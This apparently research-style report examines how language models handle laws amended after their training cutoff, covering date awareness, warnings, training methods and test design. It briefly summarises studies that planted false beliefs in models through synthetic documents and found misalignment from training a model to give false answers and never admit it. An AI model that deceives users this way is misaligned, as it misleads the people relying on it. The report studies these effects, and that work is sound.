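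Laws rarely change without notice, so a pending amendment raises the expected rate of change. Suppose a rule changes every five years on average, and each change follows about six months in which a bill is pending. The long-run rate is 0.2 changes a year, but it rises to about 2 a year while a bill is pending. For a model with a March 2026 cutoff that answers in December, nine months later, the first rate gives a 14% chance of a change and the second gives 78%. These rates are only illustrations. Some bills fail, as Colorado's 2025 House bill did, and when a vote is scheduled, estimating the chance that the bill passes is better than using a constant rate.

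### Whether models know today's date

The formula also needs today's date. When not given the date, the instruction-tuned models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested placed the present within about a year of the end of their training data. A model that makes this mistake will set *t* close to zero, so the formula will give almost no chance of a change, however old the model is.

Pęzik and colleagues found that models can misstate their own cutoff, so the starting point is uncertain too. A model that puts its cutoff too early will overestimate *t* and warn too often. If it relies on its official cutoff but has mostly learned older versions of the law, it will underestimate *t* and warn too rarely.

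Developers can put the date in the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the July 2024 instructions in *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, Anthropic gave the model the date and its training cutoff, and told it to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from the current date. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's chat apps still supplied the date as of spring 2026, but updates to these instructions don't apply to the service other companies use to build products on Claude. A company building a compliance assistant on that service should therefore make sure its own software supplies the date.

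Some models have continued to give the wrong year after being told the date. Storyboard18 reported that in November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 the date, and it kept replying that the year was still 2024.

A more common problem may be that models know the date and don't use it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, using invented appointments. In one example, a user books a health check for 6 May, comes back to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The four models that wrote out their reasoning looked up the date in 93.5% of cases when the question didn't include it. The fifth model, which didn't write out its reasoning, looked it up once in 42 attempts.

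Su and colleagues examined 346 answers that four models gave after the appointment had passed. In 116 (34%), the answer treated the appointment as upcoming even though the reasoning included the fact that its date had passed. This happened in 58 of 87 answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and in none of 84 from the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

In matched comparisons, putting today's date in the question reduced the number of such answers from 71 to 28 out of 118. Stating outright that the appointment date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 out of 123. This suggests that, for legal questions, software should calculate how long ago the model's training text ended and tell the model, for example, "Your training text ends in March 2026, nine months ago."

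The remedy may lead models to treat a planned event as if it had happened. Once the models had information that the appointment date had passed, about half of their answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, some of it hedged, although nothing showed that the user had attended. A model with information that the expected date of a vote has passed might similarly treat the bill as passed and present a draft as law, but nobody has tested this.

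### When a warning is worth its cost

A model should warn when the chance of a change, multiplied by the harm of a wrong answer, exceeds the cost of warning or checking. The table applies this test to a model nine months past its cutoff. The rates and amounts are invented, and each check costs €20 of somebody's time.

| Question | Changes per year | Chance of a change | Harm if wrong | Expected harm | Warn? |
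|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stable definition, for a routine letter | 0.02 | 1.5% | €500 | €7 | No |
| The same definition, for a large contract | 0.02 | 1.5% | €100,000 | €1,500 | Yes |
| A deadline under amendment | 2 | 78% | €5,000 | €3,900 | Yes |

The second row shows why a model can't decide from the stability of the rule alone. If the model doesn't know how much money is involved, it has to judge from the question or ask.

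A search uses a few seconds of computing instead of €20 of a person's time, so by this rule a model that can search should do so for almost any question about a deadline, and warn only about doubts that the search didn't resolve. Models don't yet judge well when to look something up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models in conversations with gaps between messages and found that they relied on old information either too much or too little.

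### Five answers to the same question

Suppose the company asks about its hiring tool on 5 December 2026, and the model's training text ends in March. That text includes the proposal to delay the deadline, but not the news that the proposal became law in July.

| Type of answer | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "The deadline was 2 August 2026. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." |
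| Dated statement | "As of March 2026, the deadline was 2 August 2026." |
| Specific warning | "In March 2026 the deadline was 2 August 2026, but a proposal to postpone it was pending. I'm not sure whether it passed. Check the Official Journal for an amendment to Article 113." |
| Search | "The deadline is 2 December 2027, under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. I checked this on 5 December 2026." |
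| Refusal | "I can't give legal advice." |

The answer with a general disclaimer is the worst of the four that give a date, because it states an outdated deadline as fact and its disclaimer could be added to any answer. *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (2023) made a related criticism of early ChatGPT answers, which said that a fact might have changed but not how likely that was.

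The dated statement is accurate, but the company has to work out that nine months is a long time for this rule. If the model has no information about a pending change, though, it can't offer much more. With the specific warning, the company knows what to look for and where. This kind of warning also works for information that is only hours old. *NewsEdits 2.0* (2024) describes a model with only an early report of a lockdown at the White House when someone asks about visiting. The model should infer that lockdowns are short and add that its information may soon be out of date.

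Searching gives the best answer if it finds the amendment. If it finds only an old copy of Article 113, the model should still warn specifically that the article may have been amended.

A refusal avoids the error but also withholds any useful information the model could give. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* scores sample answers on several criteria, and a blanket refusal passes most of them but fails one if the model could have given a well-supported answer. An answer that presents a real former standard as current law also fails. In the paper's bankruptcy appeals example, the preferred answer names the rule that sets the deadline and explains that the effect of missing it depends on the statute and the court.

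So far, models have erred more often by refusing too rarely than by refusing too much, as the German tests and Gracia's study of corrections showed. One explanation, cited in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), is that the usual ways of grading models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### Do people act on warnings?

The main argument against frequent warnings is that people stop reading them. Hospitals have the most experience with this problem, because their software warns doctors about drug interactions and overdue tests. Doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. Many of those overrides may have been right, since these systems produce many irrelevant alerts. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that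 false alarms can make overriding a habit, which leads clinicians to miss important alerts too.

Warnings about AI have had weak effects too. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up about how AI can distort a text, for example by making a political opinion seem more extreme. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a small survey of 52 people, found no significant difference between disclaimers in different positions. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. Neither study tested a warning about a particular claim.

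Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested specific warnings by giving 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that checked each answer for problems such as overconfidence or risky reliance on medical or legal advice. The tool recorded problems silently for a week and displayed them in the second week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 users agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms, and users rated 80% of the warnings about health or legal reliance as helpful. But the share of flagged answers that users challenged, fact-checked or asked sources for rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, which was not statistically significant. This measure covers only the user's next message in the chat, so it misses anyone who checked elsewhere. The tool also flagged 44% of answers in the second week, far more than a warning about pending legal changes would.

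The reply to this argument is that the problem is repeated and uninformative warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 clinicians in and around New York City. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, so clinicians did not simply get tired of them. These are correlations, and clinicians with more reminders may differ in other ways.

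This suggests that a legal assistant should warn about a given rule only once per conversation, and only when the decision rule calls for it. Hospitals have tried something similar, grading alerts by severity, but *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found only single-site evidence that such systems are workable. Wording may also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal mention of uncertainty did.

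Even a warning that most people ignore can be worthwhile. If a warning led only two in a hundred users to check the deadline in the table, it would prevent about €80 of expected harm per user and take a few seconds to read. It is harder to estimate how much each unnecessary warning makes users less likely to heed the next one.

If a model rarely gives warnings, users may take the lack of one as approval. One participant in the *Safety Nudges* study felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". A model that warns only about some rules should therefore still date every legal answer, for example with "as of March 2026", so that users don't assume it has checked the law today when it gives no warning.

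## Training and testing models to keep versions apart

Developers can change which texts a model learns from, how they present those texts, or which answers they reward, to try to reduce how often the model needs to warn about a rule. Most experiments so far used small models or facts from outside the law. None of the training experiments described here taught a model to tell a draft from an enacted law.

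### Removing superseded text

The simplest method is to leave old versions out of the training text. In the toy example of 100 undated pages about the AI Act, deleting the 70 pages with the old deadline would leave only the pages with the current deadline. Gracia points out that EUR-Lex already links acts to their corrections and consolidated versions, so the people who build training datasets could use those links to drop, replace or flag old wording. But the links lead only to official texts and would not identify the law firm alerts and blog posts that repeat an old deadline.

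Replacing a misprint in training data does little harm, because the corrected wording is the one that applies. Removing a repealed law does more, because courts often still need it. A court hearing a dispute about a debt guaranteed in 2016 usually needs the law in force in 2016, and a model trained without that law can only guess or apply the new one. Removing drafts is less harmful, but a model trained without a pending bill can't warn anyone about it.

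Older text can also help a model with newer documents. In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) trained models to sort British and EU legislation by topic, and European human rights cases by the rights at stake, then tested them on later documents. For EU legislation, a model trained on the older half of the texts scored 72.2 out of 100, compared with 76.2 for the newer half and 78.6 for both halves. The order was the same in all six tests. The model trained on both halves had twice as much text, which probably explains part of its higher score, but a developer who deletes old laws also has less text to train on.

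### Labelling documents with date and status

Instead of deleting a draft, a developer can put a header on it, such as "Commission proposal, April 2021, not adopted". The header has to go on every passage, not only the first.

Researchers were already training models with date labels in 2022. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these early methods. Dhingra and colleagues put a date in front of each passage, while Rosin and colleagues hid the date so that the model had to predict it. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) mentions later variants, including one that trains a model to work out when a document was written. These labels did not include a document's legal status.

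The best results with status labels come from Gracia's test with original and corrected passages, but those labels were in the prompt, next to the text, when the model answered. The test does not show that labels in training work, because those have to affect what the model recalls much later, when the user's question may contain no label.

One experiment gives a reason for doubt. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim. In one version, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on plausible ones, such as a claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson had refused to join a new league in 2022. Models easily spotted the notice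 when the researchers asked them directly whether the documents were trustworthy.

An old deadline is plausible, so a model might absorb it despite a "superseded" label. Labels on laws could still work better than these notices did, though Slocum and colleagues didn't test this. Every invented document about a claim had the same notice, so the notice didn't help the model predict what the document would claim. With laws, "proposal" would go with one date and "in force" with another, so the label would help the model predict the date.

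One training format did prevent the false beliefs. Each conversation began with an instruction that marked the claims as false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model no longer repeated the claims. Developers might therefore have more success training models on example conversations in which the right answer depends on a label than on documents with headers, though this is speculative.

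Labels also need the right kind of date. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave five models two revisions of a Wikipedia page, each with its collection date. Swapping the dates without changing the text lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points. Telling the models to ignore the collection date did not remove the effect. This was another prompt experiment, but it adds to the case against labelling pages with their download dates.

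### Training in date order

Developers usually shuffle the training text. If they instead order it from oldest to newest, the model trains on the latest version of a rule last.

Santosh and colleagues compared training models on documents in date order with training them on shuffled documents. Date order helped in three of the six tests. It raised the score from 80.6 to 82.3 when models sorted British legislation into broad topics, but lowered it from 67.0 to 65.9 when they predicted which human rights a court would find violated. The researchers suspect that in the three tests where date order didn't help, the models had adapted too closely to recent text. When the researchers repeated the comparison over many successive periods, date order helped in only two tests. *Replay*, which mixes some older documents in with the new ones, scored higher than shuffled training in all six, though sometimes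 by very little.

They tested each model only on later documents because, they wrote, "the practical need for performance over past data is limited". That may be true for sorting new legislation, but courts and tax offices regularly deal with past events. *TiC-LM* (2025) reports over 150 experiments with successive editions of a web archive, in which models trained only on new pages forgot much of the older material. Replaying old pages during training was essential to retain it. For law, replay would preserve the old rules but also bring back the risk of confusing them with newer versions, so the training texts would probably need labels as well.

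Training in date order seems to make facts easier to replace. In *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), small models trained in date order needed about 53 further training steps before a new fact became their top answer, compared with 89 for models trained on shuffled text. However, date labels are less useful for prediction when the text is in order, because nearly all neighbouring records share a year. In shuffled text, neighbouring records come from different years, so the year helps a model predict the rest of the record. A model trained in date order may therefore be easy to update but worse at using the date in a question. The experiment did not measure how well models use dates.

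A developer can also save a copy of the model at each stage. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes 26 such copies, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. A question about 2016 could go to the 2016 copy, which can't have learned a law passed in 2020. That copy could still have learned a draft of the law, though. Someone also has to store and run 26 models.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that models keep an internal record of the order in which they learned things during later training, even after much more training on shuffled text. Developers might be able to use that record to favour the version of a law that a model learned last, although that version could be a bill rather than the enacted law.

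### Adding a module for each period

Another approach is to leave the main model unchanged and train small add-on modules on new text. *LexTempus* (Santosh and Vuong, 2025) applies this to judgments of European courts from the 1950s to 2022. The system processes the judgments in date order and adds a module when its predictions suddenly get worse, which is treated as a sign that legal language has shifted. To handle a new passage, it blends the modules whose training text was most similar.

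The table gives the *perplexity* of several methods, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Method | Human rights judgments | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole model on new text | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| Retrain the whole model with replay | 2.45 | 4.63 |
| Train a single module | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |

LexTempus almost matched the best replay method while training only 0.8% as many parameters, but it took about 12% longer to produce an answer. The replay method needed 30% more training text, and in a case study it repeated older precedents that later ones should have replaced.

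Santosh and Vuong used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and did not ask it legal questions. Their system chooses modules by text similarity rather than date, so a question about 2016 might not reach the module trained on 2016 law.

TiMoE, a system built by Faro and colleagues, combines six small models, each trained on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about 2018, the system switches off every model trained on later pages, so later law can't influence the answer. Errors in which the system gave a fact from after the date in question fell by up to 15%. However, its general ability was weaker. It averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the pages.

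Two-year periods are too coarse for much legal work. A module for 2025 and 2026 would contain the AI Act's old deadline, the proposals to change it and the new deadline. Faro and colleagues also sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them, so a page from 2015 that was still online in 2023 could end up in the last period.

### Editing stored facts

Developers can also try to change a single fact inside a trained model. In *mechanistic editing*, they find the internal numbers that link, say, a law to its deadline, and change them directly. *Does Time Have Its Place?* shows that adjusting the attention heads that handle time-specific facts can have a similar effect. Developers can instead train the model further on many documents that contain the new fact.

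Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches using false claims so they could tell whether a change had worked. After mechanistic editing, the model often repeated the new claim but didn't apply it to related questions. Further training usually worked better. The model used the new claim in practical tasks and defended it when challenged, unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

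The training typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim. Most experiments used 40,000, which cost $16 to $80 per claim to generate with AI. That is cheap for one important deadline, but for all 32,436 article versions in the French tax collection, even $16 each would come to about $520,000 before any training. The researchers also mostly added one claim at a time. The trained models tended to bring up the new claim in answers to loosely related questions, although mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this.

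*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points to a more serious risk. Training a model on facts that contradict what it already knows can cause *misalignment*, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The experiments used false facts, but a real update can look just as false to the model. The size of the effect depended on how the documents presented the new fact. The clearest problem came from training data with instructions to give the false answer and never admit that it was false.

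For a law, the developer can avoid the contradiction by including dates. "The deadline was 2 August 2026 until an amendment postponed it on 27 July" is consistent with what the model learned earlier and keeps the old rule available for questions about past events. No one has tested whether this wording also avoids the misalignment. Santosh and Vuong also object that law often changes through gradual reinterpretation, which leaves no single fact to replace. This objection applies more to case law than to an amended deadline.

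### Rewarding justified warnings

Late in training, developers score a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score higher. If an outdated answer scores zero with or without a warning, and a needless warning loses points, the model learns never to warn. Some benchmarks would encourage this, such as the Chinese test that scored refusals as failures.

Suppose a developer uses these points instead:

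| | Rule unchanged | Rule changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer, no warning | 1 | −1 |
| Remembered answer, specific warning | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If *q* is the chance that the rule has changed, the model scores an average of 1 − 2*q* points without a warning and 0.8 − 0.3*q* with one. A warning raises the average score when *q* is above 0.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 12%. The model would therefore give the stable definition in the earlier example, which has a 1.5% chance of having changed, without a warning. It would warn about a rule that changes every five years if the model's training text ended nine months ago, because the chance of a change is 14%. If the developer deducted no points for needless warnings, the model would learn to warn every time.

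This method requires a model that can estimate *q* reasonably well and a developer with an answer key that records which rules have changed. Gracia recommends training models to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but did not test this. The closest result comes from the Chinese search agent, which learned to put dates in its searches through rewards for correct answers, but that experiment didn't involve warnings.

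### Building a test

A developer who tries any of these methods needs a test to show whether it worked. A good one takes five steps.

1. *Choose a change that alters the answer.* Cymbler and colleagues had software scan the history of French tax articles for amounts that changed from one version to the next, and then wrote the questions themselves. The legal reviewers for Prior and colleagues rejected some AI-written questions because an amendment had changed only the wording, or because the outcome was the same under both versions.
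2. *Write matched questions on each side of the change.* The facts should be the same and only the date should differ. A model that always applies new law will then get half of the questions right and half wrong, which shows its bias.
3. *Add rules that did not change.* These controls show whether a model knows the law at all and whether it warns about everything. The French test had one such control by accident, a question whose answer was still in the current text, and retrieval from current law got it right.
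4. *Fix the date the model receives.* *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined the templates that format conversations for six models. Five insert the computer's current date unless the tester sets another, so running the same test a month later gives the model different input. All six also state a fixed knowledge cutoff.
5. *Score the answer, the version and the warning separately.* Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of the German questions about recent amendments but earned full marks for applying the right version on only 14%. A single score would have hidden the lucky guesses.

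Even separate scores can be misleading. Cymbler and colleagues gave credit for naming the right article, but most of their questions already contained the article's number, so they also reported accuracy on the amount alone.

### A draft against the enacted text

The tests of Chinese, French and German law contain no drafts. The AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content would make a good question for a test that includes drafts, because the EU institutions proposed different end dates for the grace period given to existing systems.

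*A company has sold an image generator in the EU since 2025. By what date must it start marking the images as AI-generated?*

The tester asks this twice, once giving today's date as 15 June 2026, the day before Parliament voted on the amendment, and once as 15 August 2026, after it entered into force.

| Answer | If today is 15 June 2026 | If today is 15 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Correct | Replaced text taken as current |
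| 2 November 2026 | Parliament's draft taken as law | Parliament's draft taken as law |
| 2 December 2026 | Text that was not yet law | Correct |
| 2 February 2027 | Commission's or Council's draft taken as law | Commission's or Council's draft taken as law |

Two of the dates never became law, so a model that gives one of them has most likely relied on a draft. The deadline for high-risk systems would be less useful here, because a model that answers "2 December 2027" to a question set in June 2026 may have relied on the agreed draft or applied the later law too early.

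A control question could ask when the Act's first prohibitions started to apply. The answer is 2 February 2025 on both dates.

If a model's training text ends in March 2026, the August question mainly tests whether its answer includes a warning. An answer of only "2 August 2026" fails on the date, the version and the warning. If the answer adds that a proposal to extend the deadline was pending in March and that the company should check whether it passed, the date and version are still wrong for August, but the warning earns full marks. An answer of "2 December 2026, as the Commission proposed" has the right date but the wrong source.

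To test whether such a model can choose between versions, the tester has to give it the 2024 article, the drafts and the adopted amendment. One run would include status labels and another would omit them. The order of the texts should also vary, since position alone can affect a model's choice.

A developer could also use the same question to test whether labels in training work. The developer would train two copies of a small model on the same texts, with status labels in only one set, and then ask both copies the question without providing any documents. If the copy trained with labels gave the draft dates less often, that would suggest the labels worked. The test would need questions about many laws, because a difference on one question could be due to chance.

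### Can an AI judge mark the answers?

Cymbler and colleagues used software rather than an AI judge to mark the answers, because an AI judge may have the same bias towards current law that the test is meant to detect. They criticise the German study for relying on an AI judge.

Prior and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against a legal expert who independently marked 192 answers to 48 questions. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.853, where 1 would be perfect, and the judge's marks were not noticeably higher or lower than the expert's overall.

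The judge also had a reference answer that the legal reviewers had approved, so it did not have to rely on recall of the law. This weakens the French objection, which is strongest against a judge that does rely on recall. But agreement was uneven. Corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, it was 0.73–0.81 for answers based on date-filtered retrieval and only 0.59–0.64 for closed-book and web search answers. It was also lower for questions about earlier law (0.70) than about recent amendments (0.82).

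Agreement was therefore weakest where a model is most likely to apply current law by mistake, as the French argument would predict. Another possible explanation is that closed-book answers had vaguer citations, since the judge and the expert agreed least about whether an answer cited the right provisions. To settle the question, the researchers could take the answers that applied the wrong version and count how many the judge accepted and the expert rejected.

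Software checks only whether the right figure appears, so it could pass an answer that lists both the old and the new tax rate without choosing between them. It also can't judge whether an auditor was careless or a tenant's objection was valid. A sensible test would use software to check dates, amounts and citations, and an AI judge with a reference answer to check the reasoning. A lawyer would then check a sample, weighted towards closed-book answers about earlier law.

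### Keeping the answer key current

If a test question is about current law but its answer key is based on the law on a particular date, the key goes out of date when the law changes. This applies to the AI Act test, whose answers are based on the law as of 1 May 2026.

One solution is to delete questions whose answers cite statutes that have since changed, as Prior and colleagues report was done for GerLayQA, an earlier German dataset. This makes the remaining answers safer to use, but it removes the questions that could best reveal when a model relies on the wrong version of a law.

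Putting a date in every question works better. The correct answer to "What deadline did a company face on 15 June 2026?" will still be 2 August 2026 in ten years. An official correction or a retroactive law can occasionally change the answer for a past date. Some figures are also missing from the law itself. Cymbler and colleagues excluded four questions about a price ceiling that the French authorities adjust for inflation every year and publish separately.

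The answer key should record the provision and version behind each answer, and the dates when that version applied. Software can then compare these records with the official database every month and flag any answer whose version no longer applies. Published scores should include the dates of both the key and the test.

When the law changes, the test's owner can turn the outdated question into a matched pair by adding a date to it and writing a second question set after the change.
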